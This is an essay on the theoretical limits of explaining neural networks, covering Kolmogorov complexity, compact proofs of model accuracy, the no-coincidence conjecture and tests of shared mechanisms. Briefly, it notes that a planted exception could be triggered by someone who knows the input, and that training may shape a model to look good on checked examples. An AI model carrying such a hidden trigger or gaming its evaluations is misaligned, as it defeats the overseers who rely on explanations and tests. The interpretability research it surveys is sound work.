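No algorithm can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. If one could, we could write a program that goes through all strings in order, calculates the complexity of each, and outputs the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. Such a string exists because there are only finitely many programs of up to a million bits. But our program consists of the supposed algorithm and a few extra lines. If the program is at most a million bits long, it outputs a string that no program of its length can output, which is a contradiction. If it is longer, we replace the million with a much larger number, which adds only a few digits to the program.

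The obstacle is the halting problem. We can look for a short description of a string by running all shorter programs, but some of them may run forever, and we can't always tell which. The search can keep finding shorter descriptions without ever confirming that one is the shortest. Gregory Chaitin proved that for any reliable system of axioms and proof rules, there is a number L such that the system can't prove of any individual string that its complexity exceeds L, although this is true of all but finitely many strings. A program that searches through a system's proofs fits into a few kilobytes, and L isn't much larger than the program. So although anyone can show that a network has a shorter description by presenting one, nobody can prove that a description of many megabytes is close to the shortest.

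Finding the smallest Boolean circuit for a finite function is decidable, because circuits always produce an output. We can try every circuit with one gate, then every circuit with two, and so on, testing each on all inputs until one matches the function. The number of circuits grows quickly. With ten input bits and three types of two-input gate, there are about 10⁶⁰ ways to connect 20 gates. If we start from a large circuit instead of a truth table, the question is whether a smaller circuit agrees with it on every input. This question belongs to Σ₂ᵖ, as does the search for the smallest sufficient reason.

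Length is also an imperfect measure of how much there is to explain. A random string has very high complexity, but as the Alignment Research Center notes, "it's random" covers everything important about it. *Sophistication* measures only the string's structure. Informally, it is the length of the shortest program that specifies a set in which the string is a typical member. The bits needed to pick the string out of that set look random. Some of the detail in a trained network may also be noise, left over from its random starting weights. A good explanation could leave this noise out, even though an exact description has to reproduce any of it that affects the outputs.

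### The Complexity Gap Theorem

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) uses Kolmogorov complexity, K, to derive limits on explanation. Rao defines an explanation of a model f as a simpler function g that approximates f. According to the paper's Complexity Gap Theorem, there is a constant c such that if K(g) < K(f) − c, then g and f give different outputs for at least one input.

The proof is short. If g and f agreed on every input, they would be the same function, so the shortest program for g would also compute f. Then K(f) could not be greater than K(g), which contradicts the assumption. The theorem is correct, but it follows almost immediately from the definition of K(f) as the length of the shortest exact description. K(f) can also be much smaller than the length of the weights, so the theorem doesn't rule out an exact description much shorter than the weights.

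The theorem guarantees only that there is at least one error. Let f output 1 on one randomly chosen input of 1,000 bits and 0 on every other input. The explanation "always outputs 0" is roughly 1,000 bits shorter than any exact description, and it is wrong on one input out of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Rao's next theorem gives a lower bound on the worst-case error. For a yes-or-no model, that error is as large as an error can be, but it may again occur on only one input. Nobody will ever notice the exception if inputs arrive by chance, but it matters a great deal if someone planted it and knows which input to use.

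Rao also considers functions chosen at random from all those that map n bits to one bit, and states that, with high probability, every explanation shorter than almost 2ⁿ bits is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. This cannot be right, because one could store the correct outputs for 60% of the inputs and give the more common output for all the others. That explanation takes about 0.6 × 2ⁿ bits and is wrong on at most 20% of the inputs. Rao's proof does work for explanations of up to about 0.18 × 2ⁿ bits. But trained networks are very different from random functions, because their weights are already a far shorter description than a table of outputs. Ten billion 16-bit weights take up 1.6 × 10¹¹ bits, whereas a table for inputs of 1,000 tokens would have about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ rows.

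Rao also considers functions whose outputs change at a limited rate as the inputs change. He divides the input space into small cubes and stores one value for each. For a colour image with 3,072 values, dividing each range in two gives 2³⁰⁷² cubes. This shows that such a table is sufficient, but not that it is necessary. A weighted sum of 3,072 values also changes at a limited rate, and 3,072 weights describe it exactly. Rao also claims a lower bound for every function of this kind, but constant functions are an exception.

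Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a limit that takes a model's performance into account. They call an explanation completely faithful if one can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output as precisely as one likes. Let Q(y|x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. Anyone who has a completely faithful explanation can specify y by adding a code of about log₂(1/Q(y|x)) bits, because likely answers can have short codes. The explanation and the code together describe y, so apart from some small terms,

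> length of explanation + log₂(1/Q(y|x)) ≥ K(y|x)

where K(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs y when given x. If the right answers are complex and the model gives them high probability, the explanation must be long. Suzuki and Wang conclude that we should give up on complete faithfulness and explain only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for a given use.

But the explanation doesn't have to be very long to satisfy this inequality. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes up about 16,000 bits, and K(y|x) can't be much larger than that, because a program can contain the answer. For an answer of that length, the inequality therefore never requires an explanation of more than about 2,000 characters, or roughly a page. Treating a long list of prompts as a single input could give a stronger bound, but the bound would depend on the complexity of the list of answers, which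 no algorithm can compute in general. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that their theorem doesn't cover explanations that are only slightly unfaithful.

### Are the valuable abilities the unexplainable ones?

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues for a stronger limit than a trade-off between length and accuracy. Cheng compares language models with the expert systems of the 1980s, programs that followed IF–THEN rules engineers collected by interviewing experts. According to Cheng, a set of human-readable rules that completely described a language model would be equivalent to an expert system. Since expert systems have proved weaker than language models, Cheng argues that no such set can exist. Cheng concludes that the abilities that make language models better than expert systems are exactly those that rules can't capture.

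This argument uses "expert system" in two senses. If the term covers every explicit set of rules, it also covers language models, which follow explicit rules for multiplying and adding known numbers, so expert systems are not weaker than language models. If it covers only the kind of rules people wrote in the 1980s, the historical claim is true, but rules extracted from a network might be very different. Even if no readable set of rules could describe everything a model does, readable rules might describe many of its valuable abilities, such as arithmetic.

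Cheng also argues that human concepts are discrete while networks are continuous, so explaining a network in human concepts always loses information. But deployed networks store each number in a fixed number of bits, so they are discrete too. Cheng cites Gödel's incompleteness theorem to rule out networks that explain themselves. The theorem limits what a formal system can prove, but it doesn't prevent a system from containing a description of itself, and programmers have written many short programs that print their own source code. Cheng objects that if a larger system explained the network, someone would then have to explain the larger system. But we can check an explanation without understanding how its author works, just as a proof checker can verify proofs written by an AI system whose workings nobody understands.

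A weaker version of the claim is plausible. Programmers have had decades to automate skills that can be described by short lists of rules, so the skills that still need neural networks probably have long descriptions. Cheng cites Michael Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell, which applies to many human skills. This is a reason to expect explanations of networks to be long and approximate, but not a reason to think that none exist.

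### Whether one can predict a network only by running it

Dean Ball is pessimistic for a different reason in Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, an essay responding to politicians' calls for explainable AI. Ball regards neural networks as emergent orders, meaning organised systems that nobody designed, such as markets. According to Ball, such systems are often *computationally irreducible*, a term from Stephen Wolfram. No one can predict what an irreducible system will do without performing about as much computation as the system itself. Wolfram suggests that machine learning succeeds partly because it can use irreducible processes, and that requiring networks to be understandable would therefore make them less capable.

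Complexity theorists have proved that irreducible problems exist. For instance, a Turing machine can solve some problems in about n³ steps but not in n². This doesn't prove that trained networks are irreducible, and even if they were, anyone with the weights could predict a single forward pass by running it. Irreducibility would do more to make it harder to predict how an agent behaves over a long run or how a network behaves on a vast number of inputs.

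A network's average output over a vast number of inputs can sometimes be estimated more accurately by calculation than by running the network on a sample of them. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this for networks with random weights and inputs drawn from a normal distribution. The method calculates the averages and correlations of the values in each layer from those in the layer before, adding higher-order statistics when more precision is needed. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it was more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation, across budgets that differed by a factor of up to ten million. In some cases it reduced the mean squared error by a factor of more than 100. These networks are untrained, and the method estimates averages rather than individual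 outputs. Still, it can predict something about networks without running them, even though networks with random weights seem to have as little design as a network can have.

Ball accepts that engineers may make networks "fairly predictable, maybe even very predictable", and argues only that they can never be perfectly predictable. This is a good argument against laws that demand perfect explanations, but a weaker one against explanation itself, because a system that is hard to predict can have a simple mechanism.

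### Proofs that get shorter with understanding

If a table of outputs isn't an explanation, we need a way to measure what it lacks. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Jason Gross and colleagues measure how much an explanation shortens a proof. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ possible inputs. They all work in much the same way. Attention gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, so the largest usually gets most of the attention. The network then copies whichever number receives the most.

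Gross and colleagues wrote 102 procedures that calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights. The length of a proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in this calculation. The last column of the table gives the number of values that the explanation does not specify, so someone has to read them from the network.

| Type of proof | Operations | Proven accuracy | Values left open |
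|---|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Check only simplified inputs | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Also treat all small numbers alike | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Also simplify the attention calculation | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| Simplify another part, with crude error limits | 2²¹ | 0.0003% | 2¹³ |

The first proof is the table of outputs. It is exact but uses no understanding of the network, and it leaves unexplained all 64 output scores for each of the 64⁴ inputs. The second proof relies on a fact about this architecture. If the network is right on every simplified input that contains only the largest number, the last number and at most one other number from the original input, it is also right on the original. The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and the accuracy it proves is less than five percentage points lower.

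The shorter proofs depend on approximations, such as treating attention as if it depended only on the size of each number, which is nearly true. Among proofs of similar length, the proven accuracy tended to be higher for networks in which this approximation was better. The length of a proof and the strength of its conclusion can therefore together test an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for this purpose because it rewards both accuracy and simplicity.

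The test also shows how incomplete the explanation is. These transformers have 8,320 weights, which is close to 2¹³, so even the best explanation in the table leaves open about half as many values as the network has weights. The main obstacle is small errors with no apparent pattern. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately, each error was small, but a proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the proof worthless. The researchers suspect there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors mostly cancel out.

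Other researchers have since used the method on networks that add numbers on a clock face or carry out more general group operations, and again found that more detailed explanations gave better bounds. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) argues that the main barrier to using the method on larger models is having to write the proofs by hand. It proposes deriving them from a *crosscoder*, an auxiliary network that translates a model's internal values into a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

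### The no-coincidence conjecture

Compact proofs raise the question of whether there is always a reason for a network's accuracy. A network might be accurate because many small effects add up to the right answer without any underlying pattern. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested that when an outrageous coincidence seems to occur in mathematics, there is a reason for it. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a precise conjecture about circuits.

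The conjecture concerns *reversible* circuits, in which every gate gives different outputs for different inputs, so one can always recover the input from the output. Let C be a reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. C has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

This would be an extraordinary coincidence in a circuit that behaved randomly. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. We would expect about 1,024 such cases, and the probability of finding none would be roughly 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. But some circuits, such as the one that flips every bit, have the property for an obvious reason.

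The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, which takes a reversible circuit C and a string π as input, such that:

- for every circuit C with property P, V accepts C together with some string π whose length is polynomial in the size of C;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, there is no string π that V accepts.

The string π serves as the explanation. It doesn't have to be a proof, because V may also accept some circuits that lack property P. If V had to reject every circuit that lacks P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most theorists doubt. This is because any ordinary circuit D with n inputs can be turned into a reversible circuit that flips its last n bits if D outputs 0 on its first n bits, and changes nothing if D outputs 1. The reversible circuit has P exactly when D never outputs 1, so short proofs of P would give short proofs for every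 problem in coNP.

Before choosing this property, the researchers considered circuits that output 1 on every input, but a verifier could check that well enough by trying a few random inputs, without any explanation. With an extra assumption, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself.

According to the Alignment Research Center, a trained network's low error rate is a similar coincidence, since a random network would do far worse. Some structure should therefore explain it. If the conjecture is false, the center's researchers might lose confidence that networks are explainable in their sense. They don't require people to understand the explanations, which may be useful only to other algorithms.

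Even if the conjecture is true, π may be infeasible to find, especially if someone has obfuscated the circuit. The Alignment Research Center therefore hopes to watch a network during training and record each piece of structure as it appears, rather than recover everything from the finished weights. Its researchers don't yet have a nontrivial example in which they fully understand how to identify and use structure.

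### Networks with fewer than 1,500 weights

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center published a collection of tiny networks, with between 8 and 1,408 weights, as test cases. Its *AlgZoo* describes attempts to explain three that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. Here, explaining a network means deducing its accuracy from its weights, without assuming that it will do as well on new inputs as on those already tried.

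The researchers judge an explanation by comparing its error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. They also use *surprise accounting*, which counts in bits how much luck the explanation leaves unexplained. For example, if an explanation relies on a certain weight being positive, and there was no prior reason to expect this, it adds one bit. They consider a network fully understood if the total is no higher than the number of bits of selection that training needed to find the network.

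The smallest of the three networks has 10 weights, takes two numbers as input and is wrong on about one input in 13,000. Its decision depends on the difference between its two outputs, which is linear in each of a few regions. The explanation involves checking the signs and sizes of the weights (14 bits), making four comparisons between coefficients (4 bits), and finding two pairs of coefficients that are equal to within one part in 2¹¹ (22 bits). These add up to 40 bits, which is plausibly what training had to achieve. For a deeper network, checking the regions one by one would not count as understanding, because their number grows exponentially with depth and the total would soon exceed the number of bits in the weights. Under surprise accounting, a table of outputs for a large network therefore does not count as an explanation, even though every entry is correct.

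The second network has 32 weights and is right 98.5% of the time. The researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases, and they think they more or less understand the network. The third has 432 weights, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. One of its 16 units roughly stores the largest number before the latest one, and another stores how much the latest number exceeds that earlier maximum, if at all. The researchers worked out approximate roles for three more units and used the same idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But they couldn't match most of the trained network's units to those in the handmade one. Eleven units remain unexplained, and the researchers couldn't deduce the network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling can estimate it.

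*Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026) described the networks as still "remarkably challenging to fully interpret" in August 2026. That same year, verifiers proved 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million weights. Answering selected questions about a large network can therefore be much easier than fully explaining a tiny one. However, full understanding in this sense is a very demanding standard, and someone who knows the roles of the five units does understand part of how the third network works.

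### Testing whether two networks share a mechanism

If researchers knew that two networks worked in the same way, they could explain only the smaller one and avoid some of this work. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a test for this that doesn't require explaining either network. The paper defines two mechanisms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

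The test creates variants of each network by altering components that don't affect the behaviour in question, then compares the variants' internal values with those of the original networks. If the two networks work differently, a variant of the first should resemble the first more closely than the second. If they work the same way, the variant should be equally likely to be closer to either one. The score ranges from 0, when variants are always closer to their own original, to 1, when they are no more likely to be closer to their own original than to the other network.

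Sun and Toneva tried this on the problem of recognising whether ten numbers are 1 to 10 in some order. They wrote four methods based on sorting and two based on counting, and generated 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks that used the same method had high scores. Pairs that used different sorting methods scored 0.43 on average, and pairs that combined a sorting method with a counting method scored about 0.01. All these networks have nearly the same input-output table, so the test detects a difference that can't be found by asking semantic questions.

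They also tested language models on sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Average scores were 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but only 0.13 between the families. This agrees with earlier studies, which found one mechanism in the GPT-2 models and another in the Pythia models. An explanation of the Pythia model with 160 million weights should therefore also apply to the one with 2.8 billion, at least for this task.

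The scores are statistical evidence from a few hundred sentences, not proofs. The method also requires researchers to know which components matter for a task, and finding a small set of them is hard in general. Sun and Toneva also cite the problem that one subnetwork may fit several algorithms and one algorithm may fit several subnetworks. If so, even a perfect method might not find a single correct account of the mechanism.

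### A feasible aim

An explanation could be complete in a more limited sense if it answered every question on a stated list, for a stated set or distribution of inputs and within a stated tolerance for error, and came with a proof or a test that it did. The second proof about the largest of four numbers comes close to this. The inputs are all 64⁴ sequences, each equally likely, and the question is how often the network is right. The proof gives an answer that is off by less than five percentage points, though it doesn't show what the network outputs when it is wrong.

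Each of these limits removes a specific obstacle. An explanation that is allowed some error can leave out noise and rare exceptions, so the Complexity Gap Theorem no longer prevents it from being much simpler than the network. A fixed list of questions excludes the huge families of questions whose answers would solve every logic puzzle of a certain size. If the inputs are restricted, a proof can rely on regularities that don't hold for all inputs. The remaining task may still be hard, since even a single question about a limited set of inputs can be NP-hard.

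*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* applies the idea to language models. Researchers often replace part of a model with a network that uses a short list of labelled features to represent the same values, and explain the replacement. The paper uses a verifier to calculate the greatest possible difference between the original values and the replacement's over a region of internal values around those produced by a sentence and its paraphrases. In GPT-2, the difference was larger in later layers. Training the sixth layer's replacement using such bounds reduced the proven difference by about 90%, and the replacement used 81% fewer features at a time.

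But only two or three of the twenty most active features provably stayed among the top twenty when the wording changed. A reviewer who relied on the features could therefore judge two versions of the same request differently. The replacement may not be the cause, since swapping a single word for a synonym changed GPT-2's own next-token prediction in 21% of sentences. The guarantees also cover one layer at a time, not the whole model.

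Choosing the inputs is difficult for a general-purpose model, because nobody can write down the distribution of what people will ask. The Alignment Research Center suggests estimating this distribution from real examples, while still deducing the model's behaviour from its weights. Examples are a safer guide to what people ask than to how the model behaves, because training may have shaped the model to look good on the examples that people check. Rare inputs remain a problem even with a good estimate. Ball quotes Chris Olah of Anthropic, who suspects that most of a network's features may be too rare for researchers ever to identify. An explanation that is 99.9% accurate on typical inputs could miss all of these features, including any that lead to catastrophic behaviour. Researchers would have to estimate the probability of such behaviour directly, with a much smaller tolerance for error.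 The advantage of Wu and colleagues' method over sampling grows as events become rarer, but so far they have shown this only for networks with random weights.
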